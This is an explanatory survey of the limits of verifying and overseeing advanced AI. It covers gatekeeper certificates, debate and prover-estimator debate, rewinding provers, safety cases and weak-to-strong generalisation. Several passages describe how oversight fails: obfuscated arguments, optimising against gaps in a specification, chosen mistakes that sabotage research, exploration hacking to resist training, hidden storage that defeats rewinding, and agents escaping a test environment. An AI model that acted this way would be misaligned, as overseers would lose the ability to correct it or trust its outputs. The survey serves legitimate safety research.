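Pérez-Acle's preprint asks how much a less ambitious gatekeeper could do. An AI assistant writes programs, and the gatekeeper reads each one and decides whether it may run. Every decision must rest on a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. For example, the certificate that a program opens the safe could be the number of steps it takes to do so. A checker would run the program for that many steps and see. What certificates can establish depends on the rule:

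| Rule | Can certificates confirm every violation? | Can certificates confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never open the safe | Yes. Anyone who runs the program will eventually see it happen. | No. A program that has behaved so far may open the safe at the next step. |
| Publish the same report whatever a certain secret is | No. If one version of the report is shorter, the program may just be slow to finish it. | No. Two versions that match so far may differ later. |
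| Answer every customer eventually | No. A customer who has waited for a year may get an answer tomorrow. | No. There is always another customer, who may never get an answer. |

Certificates can confirm that a program meets a requirement on its visible behaviour only if a finite record of that behaviour can establish compliance, whatever the program does later. Pérez-Acle therefore advises writing requirements in that form where possible, for example "publish a signed statement before acting". Compliance with this requirement is easy to confirm, but a program could publish the statement and then do damage.

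A gatekeeper that never admits an unsafe program will also reject some safe ones. Consider a program that searches for the gatekeeper's certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. If the certificate existed, the program would find it and open the safe, so a reliable gatekeeper never issues it. The program therefore searches forever and does no harm, but can't be certified. It only needs to be slightly longer than the gatekeeper's own code.

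A time limit makes all these questions decidable. To learn whether a program opens the safe within a million steps, the gatekeeper can run it for a million steps in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do no damage. A gatekeeper that is always right must take about the whole time limit on some programs, even if it reads the code instead of running it. Otherwise, a program could run the gatekeeper's procedure on its own code and still have time to do the opposite of what the procedure predicted.

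Limiting a system to finite memory doesn't make it much easier to check either. A machine with 300 bits of memory has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible states, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Pérez-Acle also proves that an always-correct checker needs roughly as much memory as the programs it checks. A much smaller overseer therefore can't expect to settle every question about a large system unaided.

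But a gatekeeper doesn't have to settle every question. It needs a checkable list that includes every program it is obliged to admit and no program it is obliged to refuse:

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

Here O is the set of programs that must be admitted, A is the list, and P is the set of all safe programs. The list can include or omit any other safe program. Linux uses this approach for eBPF programs, which are small extensions that run inside its kernel. A verifier admits only those it can prove safe and rejects the rest, including some safe ones.

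Crude lists can exclude many safe programs. Pérez-Acle tried the simplest possible list, which admits only programs that don't contain the forbidden action anywhere. It admitted 71.9% of the safe programs in toy models with three states, but only 47.3% in models with five states.

To see how often hard cases arise by chance, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions. About 1.6% were unsafe. A test that ran each program for 8 steps caught every unsafe program of length 4 but missed 30.2% of those of length 24. With 16 steps it missed 2.9% of the unsafe programs of length 24, and with 32 steps it missed 0.2%. With 64 steps it missed two unsafe programs in the whole collection, and with 128 or more it missed none.

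Even when run for 64 steps or longer, the test for the rule about secrets still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of the compliant programs, depending on program length. The wrongly rejected programs that Pérez-Acle examined published the same endless report at different speeds, so one version was longer than the other whenever the test stopped.

Pérez-Acle also wrote a program to defeat each of eight gatekeepers. The gatekeeper that ran the program for the full time limit was right every time, and the other seven were wrong every time. The problem therefore comes mainly from programs designed to cause it. This is reassuring about accidental harm from simple code, but random instructions are weak evidence of what a superhuman agent would write, because an agent that wanted a harmful program to pass would look for these exceptions.

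### The complexity results of 2025 and 2026

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern programs with unlimited time and memory. As Agarwal acknowledges, a deployed language model reads a limited amount of text and stores numbers with limited precision, so the theorems don't strictly apply to it. Four recent papers argue that verification faces serious barriers even for finite systems. All four came out as preprints, and none lists a journal or conference that has reviewed it.

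Agarwal argues that no verification method can have all three of these properties:

- **Soundness:** it never certifies a misaligned system.
- **Completeness:** it certifies every aligned system.
- **Tractability:** its running time grows no faster than some power of the system's size.

A verification method can have any two of soundness, completeness and speed. Exact solvers can be sound and complete for simple properties of neural networks, but they may take exponential time. Other tools quickly compute bounds on a network's outputs over a restricted range of inputs, but certify nothing outside that range. A method that always answers "aligned" is complete and fast, but it is useless because it also approves misaligned systems.

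Part of the argument rests on a 2017 proof by Katz and colleagues that checking even simple properties of a neural network is NP-complete. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. The rest of the argument concerns testing. Suppose a system receives numbers between 0 and 1 and answers "yes" to every number above a threshold. It counts as aligned if the threshold is at most 0.05. Systems with thresholds of 0.04 and 0.06 give different answers only to numbers between those values, so a tester who tries no number in that range can't tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

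This is a limit on testing from outside, but anyone who can read the system's code can look up the threshold. The proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by giving it inputs, so it doesn't rule out a proof based on the code.

Yao (2025) argues in *The Alignment Trap* that checking a highly expressive system on every possible input is coNP-complete. One harmful input is enough to show that the system is unsafe, but a proof that none exists may be far too long to use. This is a finite version of the asymmetry between confirming violations and confirming compliance. Yao assumes that only a worst-case guarantee counts as safety, and that the error people will tolerate shrinks towards zero as systems become more capable.

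Yao also claims that safe systems have measure zero among all possible systems, so a system picked at random would almost certainly be unsafe. Developers don't pick systems at random, though, so this claim doesn't rule out building a safe one. Similarly, a line on a sheet of paper has zero area, but someone with a ruler can still place a point on it.

Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a system can rewrite itself in any computable way, no algorithm can always tell in advance whether a safety property will survive the next rewrite. This is Rice's theorem applied to the property of staying safe. He argues that a second AI system couldn't solve the problem by supervising the first, because it would have to be just as general and would need a supervisor of its own. Löb's theorem creates a separate difficulty for a system that has to trust the proofs of a successor that reasons as it does.

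However, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people can in principle check one fixed system on fixed hardware, and that his theorem may not apply if the system can choose only from a small set of approved changes. His theorem is therefore a good argument against letting a system rewrite itself freely, but it is much less relevant to a system that needs permission for each kind of change.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some models no efficient filter outside the model can reliably tell harmful requests or outputs from harmless ones.

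### Choosing which programs to build

These results leave open whether people can control a superintelligent system. Even if no method works for every possible system, one may work for the systems people decide to build. Nobody needs to run HaltHarm, for instance. A gatekeeper that refuses every program without a proof of safety would keep people safe from HaltHarm, though it would also refuse many harmless programs. Alfonseca and colleagues don't count this as containment, because their definition requires a containment strategy to let every harmless program run.

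They use the busy beaver problem to illustrate how hard prediction can be. It asks which program of a given size, among very simple programs that eventually stop, writes the most symbols. No general method can answer this for every size. When they wrote, about 40 programs with five internal states were still unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge resolved the last of them and checked the result in Coq, a proof assistant similar to Lean. The winner was the best candidate known since 1989, which runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. The general problem remains undecidable, but the question has been answered for programs with five states.

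*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers should build systems to be provably aligned from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary ones. It proposes starting with operations that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it. A version of the argument appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

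An ordinary neural network can be proved to halt, because it does a fixed amount of arithmetic for each input. Developers can then add a judge, a program that accepts or rejects each output, and replace any rejected output with a harmless default. The combined system's output always passes the judge's test, whatever the network does. This guarantee can fail if an agent runs the network repeatedly, because the agent may never produce a final result to check. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter that forces the agent to finish.

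Gumbau Mezquita replies that checking one halting system gives no guarantee about every finite system it might later turn into. This is true, but it matters only if the system is free to turn into any of them. The judge is a bigger problem, because Melo and colleagues assume it is given, though they acknowledge that defining it is the main practical difficulty. Overseers who had a program that reliably rejected bad thirty-year economic plans would already have solved much of their problem.

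Alfonseca and colleagues rejected the idea of building only programs that people can verify. They argued that verification works only for highly restricted programs, such as those for train scheduling, whereas a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take the state of the world as its input. The point about language is weak, because the seL4 operating-system kernel is written mainly in C, which can express any computation, and its developers proved in 2009 that the code meets its specification.

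The seL4 specification describes what happens inside a computer, but harm to people depends mostly on what happens outside it. Trained networks are also harder to reason about than code that people wrote with a proof in mind. Each addition and multiplication in a network is simple, but nobody knows how to combine facts about billions of them into a proof that the network is honest.

### Guaranteed safe AI

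Even without such a proof, developers may be able to prove something about the effects of what an AI system does. David Dalrymple and colleagues call a family of methods with this aim guaranteed safe AI. As *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) defines it, the approach has three parts:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
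- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or a reliable upper limit on the probability that it won't.

The world model can omit details that don't matter to the specification, but it has to include all the effects that do and, where feasible, allow for more possibilities than will actually occur.

Suppose an agent sets the chlorine dose for a city's water. The specification requires between 0.2 and 4 milligrams per litre at every tap. According to the world model, the water loses at most 20% of its chlorine each hour and takes no more than 6 hours to reach any tap. In the worst case, a dose d has fallen to

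d × 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26d

by the time it reaches the farthest tap. Any dose of at least 0.77 therefore leaves enough chlorine there, and any dose up to 4 is acceptable even next door to the plant. The verifier only has to check that the agent's dose lies between 0.77 and 4. It doesn't need to understand how the agent chose it, so a very simple program could reliably oversee a very capable agent on this point.

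AI progress in mathematics may help most with verification. Developers of systems such as seL4 spent years writing proofs by hand. AI systems can now write some mathematical proofs in Lean, which software can check automatically. If they become as good at proofs about software and physical equipment, the length of a safety proof may stop being a serious obstacle.

Proofs about systems that contain language models are still narrow. *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) presents 22 types of machine-checked certificate for such systems. One concerns how sensitive a text's numerical representation is to edits. The mathematics is correct, but the guarantee covers only texts that satisfy a certain inequality. In tests, 98–100% of long paragraphs satisfied it, but only 20–30% of short adversarial queries did.

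A program can check that inequality, but a guaranteed safe AI proof also depends on the world model being right, which only observation can show. Suppose one old pipe takes 15 hours to deliver water instead of the 6 the model assumes. A dose of 1 milligram per litre could then fall to 0.04 by the last tap, leaving the water unsafe even though the proof is still valid.

The framework allows for some of this uncertainty because the verifier can use several world models at once, but engineers have to think of a possibility before they can include it. If they suspect the slow pipe and include a model with it, the farthest tap needs a dose of at least 5.7, which is too much for the taps near the plant. The verifier then rejects every dose, and the engineers know they have to fix the pipe.

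A more rigorous proof can't make up for a doubtful model. Suppose the verifier shows that the chance of unsafe water is below one in a million if the model is right, but the engineers think there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The total risk could then be as high as about 1%, and improving the proof would hardly lower it.

Optimisation can make mistakes in the model or the specification more harmful, as it does with errors in a reward score. An agent looking for the cheapest plan that the verifier accepts will tend to save money on whatever the model and specification leave out. If the specification covers only chlorine, for example, the agent could save money by letting the water become corrosive enough to dissolve lead from old pipes.

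For the thirty-year economic plan, the world model would have to cover firms, voters, foreign governments and other AI systems. The overseers would have to judge this model instead of the plan. That might be easier, since they could test the model on past data and reuse it for other plans. But no existing economic model is good enough to support such a guarantee. If the overseers asked a superhuman agent to write one, they would have to decide whether to trust its work.

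## Judging work that is too hard to check

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker overseer judge work too hard for it to judge alone. For example, a developer might train a model to read hundreds of pages of a company's records and report which laws the company has broken. An expert could grade each report by reading every page, but that could take days for a single training example, and on harder work the expert might still get it wrong. Most proposals use AI systems to break the job down until the overseer has only a small question to answer.

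### Debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed having two models debate each other. The models give different answers to a question and argue in front of a judge weaker than either. The judge picks a winner, and training rewards that model.

Suppose a company made 1,048,576 payments last year, and a model claims that they add up to £50 million. Its opponent disputes this. The first model must then give a total for each half of the list, and the judge checks that the two add up to £50 million. If the £50 million total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong too, and the opponent says which. The first model splits that half again, and so on. After 20 splits only one payment is left, and the judge compares it with the receipt. An opponent that picks a wrong half each time will always expose a false total, and the judge only has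 to do 20 additions and read one receipt.

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory they need, to work out what such a judge could decide. They assumed that the judge has only polynomial time, so its number of steps grows no faster than some power of the problem's size. If one model gives the judge a written solution, the judge can settle problems in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If perfect players debate, the judge can settle everything in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains NP and is probably much larger.

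The same splitting shows why. Suppose a calculation takes 2¹⁰⁰ steps, but the computer's memory always fits on one page. The first model writes down what the memory held halfway through, and the opponent picks the half to challenge as mistaken. They then split that half in the same way. After 100 splits, the judge has to check only one step.

This result requires debaters with unlimited computing power, because a debater has to know what the memory held after 2⁹⁹ steps. It also requires one debater to argue for the truth. Irving and colleagues hoped that training would lead to this because lying would be harder than refuting a lie, but they acknowledged that lying might not be harder.

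"AI Safety via Debate" also reports an experiment on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The judge was a small classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. Two agents saw the whole image. One claimed the correct digit, the other claimed a wrong one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The lying agent could choose misleading pixels but couldn't invent any. The classifier was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time with pixels from a debate.

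### Why the proof must work for any judge

Debate is a type of interactive proof, in which a weak verifier questions a strong prover that it doesn't trust. Suppose a wine taster claims that two wines are different, and a sceptic can't taste any difference. The sceptic secretly pours one and asks which it is, then repeats the test. If the wines are the same, the taster can only guess, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million. After 20 right answers, the sceptic can be confident that the wines differ without learning to tell them apart. In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day (2025) had neural networks play the prover and the verifier on a puzzle about graphs and on checking code.

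Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE (1992) shows that one prover can convince a polynomial-time verifier of any true answer in PSPACE. This seems to improve on debate because it needs no second model and nobody has to be honest, but it works only if the verifier knows every detail of the calculation. The verifier needs those details because Shamir's method turns the calculation into algebra, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "not x" becomes 1 − x. The verifier then asks for values at numbers other than 0 and 1, where a false calculation rarely agrees with the true one.

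Human judgement doesn't come in that form. An expert can say whether a clause in a contract is fair, but can't say what the answer would be if one of the yes-or-no facts about the clause had the value 7. Theorists therefore treat the expert as an oracle, a source of answers whose inner workings nobody can inspect. A proof relativises if it works for every oracle. Irving and Simon Marshall, both then working with the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), argued in 2025 that interactive proofs have to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. The PSPACE result for debate relativises because the judge only asks the oracle ordinary questions, but Shamir's theorem does not relativise.

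A cleverer method with one prover can't fix this in general. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that no such method can efficiently check every computation that uses an oracle. Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) that the difficulty comes from computations that depend on every answer being right. Suppose the conclusion depends on whether an expert would say yes to an odd number of a million questions. One false answer reverses the conclusion, so a verifier with a single untrusted prover would have to check every answer. In a debate, an honest opponent can point to the false one.

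### Obfuscated arguments

In 2023 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras introduced doubly-efficient debate for models that, like real ones, have limited computing power. An honest debater needs only polynomial time, and the judge needs far less. But the debater has to write out its whole argument in steps that a person could judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that writes software. The model would have to explain every piece of its code so fully that the explanation already answered any plausible criticism. In the original kind of debate, a reviewer could question one function, then one line of it, and the model would have to explain only that line.

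They gave up this shortcut because of obfuscated arguments, a problem that the AI researcher Beth Barnes described in 2020. A dishonest debater can split an easy question into hard ones, so that both debaters know there is a mistake somewhere but neither can find it.

For example, suppose a debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, although it is the product of two 300-digit primes. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Nine of these claims are true. The opponent knows that one is false, because the Miller–Rabin test can quickly show that a number isn't prime without finding its factors. But to identify the false claim, the opponent would have to factor the number, and nobody knows a practical way to do that on an ordinary computer, so it has to guess. If the first debater then splits the range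 the opponent chooses into ten, and does the same with the next choice, the opponent has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of guessing right all three times. If it guesses wrong even once, the debate ends with a range that contains no factor, and the dishonest debater wins.

The judge can't take an opponent's word that there is a mistake somewhere, because a dishonest opponent could say the same about a true claim. In this example the judge could run the Miller–Rabin test, but most questions have no such test. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, obfuscated arguments arose naturally in earlier experiments, so debaters may discover them without anyone setting out to build one.

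### Prover-estimator debate

In 2025 Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a debate between two models, a prover and an estimator. The prover splits its claim into subclaims. The estimator, its opponent, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, but doesn't have to find where the mistake is. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right, and the two models repeat the process on that subclaim. A person judges only the last subclaim.

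The prover gains points by showing that the estimates are inconsistent. Suppose the estimator gave a subclaim a probability of 60%, but its later estimates for the parts of that subclaim imply 90%. A prover that called the 60% too low gains 0.3 times the points at stake in that round, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the person's judgement replaces the estimates. The number of points at stake rises each round, so an estimator that lies early loses more later than it gained.

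In the prime number example, the estimator can say that exactly one range contains a factor and that each range is equally likely to be the one. It then gives each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the overall claim no chance, which is consistent. Suppose the prover picks a range and says that 90% is too low, and the correct answer for that range is then revealed. The prover gains 0.1 in the nine cases out of ten where the range contains no factor and loses 0.9 in the one case where it does, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscation.

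If the number is prime, an estimator that gives the same answers will lose 0.1 every time. An honest prover can therefore still win, but how much it wins depends on how stable its argument is. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each subclaim from its true value with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. The table compares three arguments with six subclaims each.

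| Argument | Smallest change that overturns it | ρ | Honest prover's guaranteed reward after five levels of splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of six steps, all of which must be right | One step | 6 | 1/46,656 |
| Four of six studies find that a drug works, so it probably does | One of the four favourable studies | 4 | 1/4,096 |
| All six studies find that it works | Three of the six studies | 2 | 1/64 |

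Suppose, for example, that there are four favourable studies and one of them, chosen at random, is wrong. Each study then has a 25% chance of being wrong, but the favourable studies always lose their majority, so ρ = 1/0.25 = 4. With d levels of splitting, the guaranteed reward is 1/ρ^(d+1).

A small reward makes oversight expensive. The estimator can keep a dishonest prover's gains below any chosen amount η, but the computing it needs, measured in calls to the prover's own abilities, grows in proportion to

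q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

where q is the number of subclaims at each step and n is the length of the problem. To tell honest provers from dishonest ones, η must be smaller than the honest prover's reward. Moving from the last row of the table to the first therefore multiplies the cost by about 530,000. The factor 2^(3q) is about 260,000 for six subclaims and a billion for ten, so each step can have only a few.

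Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that stability is a natural requirement, because people should be suspicious of a conclusion that depends on combining many uncertain claims in exactly the right way. The method works well for questions with a lot of independent evidence, as in medicine or law, but badly for long chains of reasoning, such as the thirty-year economic plan. An honest prover with an unstable argument may fail to win, but instability doesn't help a dishonest one, so the requirement makes the method less useful without making it less safe.

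AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of open research problems, points out that most real arguments have at least one unstable step. For instance, the prover may have to interpret the question first, and if it misreads the question, all its evidence will be about the wrong one. AISI also warns that evidence from an AI system may look independent when it all comes from the same source. For example, six studies based on the same faulty data provide little more support than one.

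Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that, under two conditions, the prover in prover-estimator debate answers correctly at equilibrium with a probability above 1 − 5ε. At equilibrium, the prover has settled on a strategy, the estimator responds as well as it can, and neither can gain more than a small amount by changing. The two conditions are that the problem has a stable argument and that the prover can answer the argument's subclaims. Each may fail in at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of cases. For ε = 1%, ρ = 4 and five levels (d = 5), the prover is right more than 95% of the time, but each condition may fail in only about two cases in a million.

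The main theorem in the first version of this work contained an error. The definition of stability used conditional probabilities (the chance of one subclaim given others) instead of each subclaim's overall probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### Proofs without a truthful prover

Debate works only if a capable opponent argues for the truth. That is a strong assumption if a developer doesn't know whether it can trust any of its models, particularly if both debaters are copies of the same one. Chen, Kalai and Xi remove the opponent. Their method can't work for every computation, so they look for types of computation where one untrusted prover is enough.

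One type is a robust computation, whose result stays the same if a small fraction of the oracle's answers are wrong. Suppose that whether a long contract is acceptable depends on 10,000 small judgements, each of which takes an expert a minute. If the conclusion would survive errors in up to 5% of them, a prover defending a false conclusion needs a record with more than 500 wrong answers. An expert who checks one answer at random therefore has more than a 5% chance of finding a wrong one. The chance that 60 random checks all miss is less than

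0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

so an hour's work exposes the false claim more than 95% of the time. With 300 checks, the chance of missing it falls to about one in five million. The expert would need no more checks if the record contained ten million judgements.

The prover must commit to its record before it knows which answers the expert will check. Otherwise it could make sure those answers were right. In the fastest version of the protocol, the prover first sends a short cryptographic fingerprint of the record. It then proves that it has a record with that fingerprint and that the conclusion follows from that record. The verifier waits until after this proof to choose which answers to check.

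This version is secure only if the prover can't break the cryptography, which a superhuman agent might be able to do. Chen and colleagues also have a version that works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but in that version the verifier's work grows with the size of the computation.

They expect that overseers could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. Like averaging many judges' scores, this helps with random errors but not shared ones. If every expert misunderstands the effect of a tax, the prover can correctly prove a conclusion that depends on that error. AISI also lists systematic human error as a major problem for debate.

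Robustness is also a strong requirement when later questions depend on earlier answers. If an expert wrongly decides on page one that a contract falls under French law, all the later questions may be about the wrong legal system. Robustness requires the conclusion to hold despite this error too.

The other type of computation uses an oracle that behaves like a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree 1,000 agree at no more than 1,000 points, so a verifier that picks one of a trillion points at random will miss a difference between them at most once in a billion times. The verifier needs to ask this kind of oracle only one question. Databases can be put in this form, but human judgement can't, for the same reason that it doesn't work with Shamir's method.

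Both methods require the overseers to describe the computation they want to check, so they need to know how to do the task in principle, even if they lack the time to do it. Chen and colleagues leave open the case where the overseers don't know how even in principle. To check the thirty-year economic plan, the overseers would need a procedure that could determine whether the plan was good if enough experts answered enough questions, and nobody has such a procedure.

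In *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?*, Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız (2026) suggest another approach, in which the oracle digitally signs each answer. The verifier can then confirm that the prover didn't invent any answers without asking the questions again, so the computation needn't be robust. But a trustworthy source has to sign every answer, which is practical if the oracle is a database or a laboratory instrument. If the oracle is a person, that person would have to answer all 10,000 questions about the contract, so the method would save no expert time.

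### Rewinding the prover

With an AI system, unlike a person, an overseer can save the system's state, ask a question, and then restore the saved state, so that the system has no memory of the question. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this method instead of a cryptographic fingerprint.

Suppose the verifier needs entries 512 and 90,000 of the prover's record. It asks for entry 512, rewinds the prover, and asks for entry 90,000. The prover has no access to one question while answering the other, so it can't adjust its answers to fit the pair. In effect, it has to answer from a fixed record. This works even against a prover with unlimited computing power, as long as the verifier can rewind it. The method uses no cryptography, which Guan and colleagues see as an advantage, partly because recent AI-generated results, still under review, cast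 doubt on some common cryptographic assumptions.

An experiment tested the protocol on MNIST. The oracle was a classifier like the judge in the 2018 debate experiment. Each computation gave this classifier many different sets of six pixels from one image and determined whether a majority of its answers favoured a particular digit. The largest computation used 2²⁶ sets, or about 67 million. The verifier checked a median of about 76 answers, which hardly changed with the size of the computation. The chance of accepting a false result was below one in a trillion.

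The number follows from the sampling formula. The conclusions in this test typically survived errors in about 31% of the answers. If 31% of the answers were wrong, the chance that 77 random checks would all miss the errors would be 0.69⁷⁷, or less than one in two trillion. If the conclusions survived errors in only 5% of the answers, the same confidence would take about 555 checks.

Asking the oracle fewer questions didn't always save time. The verifier was slower than a direct calculation until the computation reached about seven million sets of pixels, though at the largest size it took only about an eighth of the time. The prover took about 60 times as long as a direct calculation. But the oracle was a classifier whose answers were already stored in a table, so looking up each one took almost no time. With a human expert as the oracle, the number of questions would matter much more.

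The test used only honest provers and measured the resources the protocol required. Guan and colleagues also picked images for which the conclusion was fairly robust. They acknowledge that the verifier could have estimated a simple majority by sampling pixel sets without a prover. The protocol is useful for computations that do more with the answers than take a majority, but they didn't test any.

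The guarantee fails if the prover can store information somewhere that the overseer doesn't rewind. For example, an agent might record earlier questions in an outside file or in a message to another model. Overseers therefore need to isolate the prover completely while they question it. This can be difficult, as it was in July 2026, when OpenAI agents escaped from their test environment.

### Experiments with human and model judges

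Experiments with arguments in ordinary language have had encouraging results. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues asked people to judge questions about long texts that they couldn't read. The judges were right 84% of the time after a debate between two people who had read the text, and 74% of the time after talking to a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as the debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time with a debate and 60% without one. For weaker models acting as judges, the figures were 76% and 48%.

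Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested model judges on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics and coding. Debate did better than a single adviser on all of them, but it was clearly better than letting the judge answer alone only when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. The results of that second comparison were mixed on the other tasks.

A debater can quote from a text that the judge hasn't read, but can less easily make up for ideas that the judge lacks. Aschenbrenner expected this to limit AI assistance, and it is the limit that matters most with superhuman agents. The experiments also used questions with known answers so that the researchers could score the judges.

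Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, asked how the chance of success changes as the gap in ability grows. They measured ability on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A player with a rating 400 points below an opponent's can expect to score

1 / (1 + 10^(400/400)) = 1/11

or about 9%. General ability matters more in some tasks than in others, so they estimated how much it helped overseers, and the systems trying to get past them, in four games. They then modelled nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which can then check a stronger one still.

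| Game | Estimated chance of successful oversight at a general gap of 400 points |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies | 13.5% |
| Finding a backdoor in code | 10.0% |
| A war game | 9.4% |

The chances were lower still for larger gaps. These figures depend on the rules of each game and on curves fitted to the models of the time, so they aren't forecasts for any real system. They do suggest that debate loses less effectiveness than some other forms of oversight when the overseer is weaker. But oversight that fails almost half the time would not be enough for a system that could cause a catastrophe.

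### A safety case based on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. In 2025 Marie Buhl and colleagues outlined one for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage the work, for example by reporting false results. The developer trains it through debate. The argument has four main claims:

1. The system has become good at the debate game.
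2. A system that is good at the game is mostly honest.
3. It won't become much less honest while in use.
4. The company can tolerate the mistakes that remain.

The theorems about debate mainly support the second claim. They limit the average error, but the fourth claim depends on which answers are wrong. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions for a research project and gets 1% of them wrong. Ten random mistakes may do little damage, but a system that could choose where to make its mistakes might make them on the ten questions that mattered most.

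A system can also have a lot of freedom in choosing among honest answers. In the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases*, Pfau (2025), a member of AISI's alignment team, gives the example of a research assistant whose suggestions are all reasonable but consistently lead people away from a line of research it knows about. Each suggestion might do well in a debate. Pfau's team has looked for training methods that would make the system choose unpredictably among equally good answers, so that it couldn't use these choices for its own purposes.

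The first claim is about what training produces, which the theorems don't cover. They prove that honesty wins at equilibrium, but a developer has to train real neural networks and then find out whether they have reached it. Pfau describes this as an empirical question. Mathematicians can prove that training converges for certain simple problems, but these proofs don't apply to large neural networks.

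A model might also prevent training from changing it by deliberately avoiding its best answers, which is called exploration hacking. Suppose honest answers of a certain kind would earn a higher reward, but the model gives one only once in a million attempts. In 100,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it never gives one, so training has none to reinforce. The reward levels off, and the developer may think the model has learned all it can.

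Pfau suggests some ways to look for exploration hacking. Researchers could make small changes to the model's internal numbers and see whether its performance holds up. They could also search for situations where it would behave badly, probably using tools that examine the model's internals. In April 2025, he said the field was still far from results that would rule out exploration hacking.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use the prover's average reward to tell whether prover-estimator training had worked. At equilibrium, a prover can earn a high reward only if it usually answers correctly. But the proof shows only that some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's reward low, not that training will find that estimator. If the real estimator is poorly trained or deliberately plays badly, a dishonest prover could also earn a high reward.

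## What a strong system learns from a weak supervisor

Debate and related methods are meant to improve the overseer's judgement. Another hope is that a strong system could learn the right lesson from poor judgement, as a good student can learn from a textbook full of misprints. Weak-to-strong generalisation is when a strong model trained on a weaker supervisor's labels outperforms that supervisor.

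Researchers measure it by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score the same strong model reaches after training on correct labels. If the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student 78% and the ceiling model 90%, the PGR is 18/30 = 0.6. A student that copies all its supervisor's answers has a PGR of 0. A student with a PGR of 1 has reached its ceiling, but in this example it would still answer 10% of questions incorrectly.

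### The 2023 experiments

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023), from OpenAI's superalignment team, was the first large test. Nobody could study people supervising superhuman models, so the team used small models in place of the people. They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. All the models belonged to the GPT-4 family, but the computing power used to pretrain them varied by a factor of about ten million.

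| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What helped |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence in its own answers raised the PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 at the widest gap |
| Finding the best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 across small gaps | Passing the labels up through models of intermediate size |
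| Predicting which ChatGPT answer people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | Extra training on unlabelled text from the task, which still left much of the gap |

The third task had the worst results, and it matters most for alignment because developers optimise models against this kind of prediction. The confidence method favours the student's answers over its supervisor's, which is a good idea only if the student can work out the right answer and tends to give it.

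Students with much weaker supervisors often improved early in training, then got worse before finishing their first pass through the labels, as they began to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have raised the PGR by about 0.15, but finding that moment requires correct labels, as it does with reward overoptimisation.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

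The most striking recent result came from AI systems doing the research. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters supervised one with 4 billion. Two people spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Claude agents then worked on the problem for five more days, or 800 hours across all the agents, and reached 0.97 at a cost of about $18,000.

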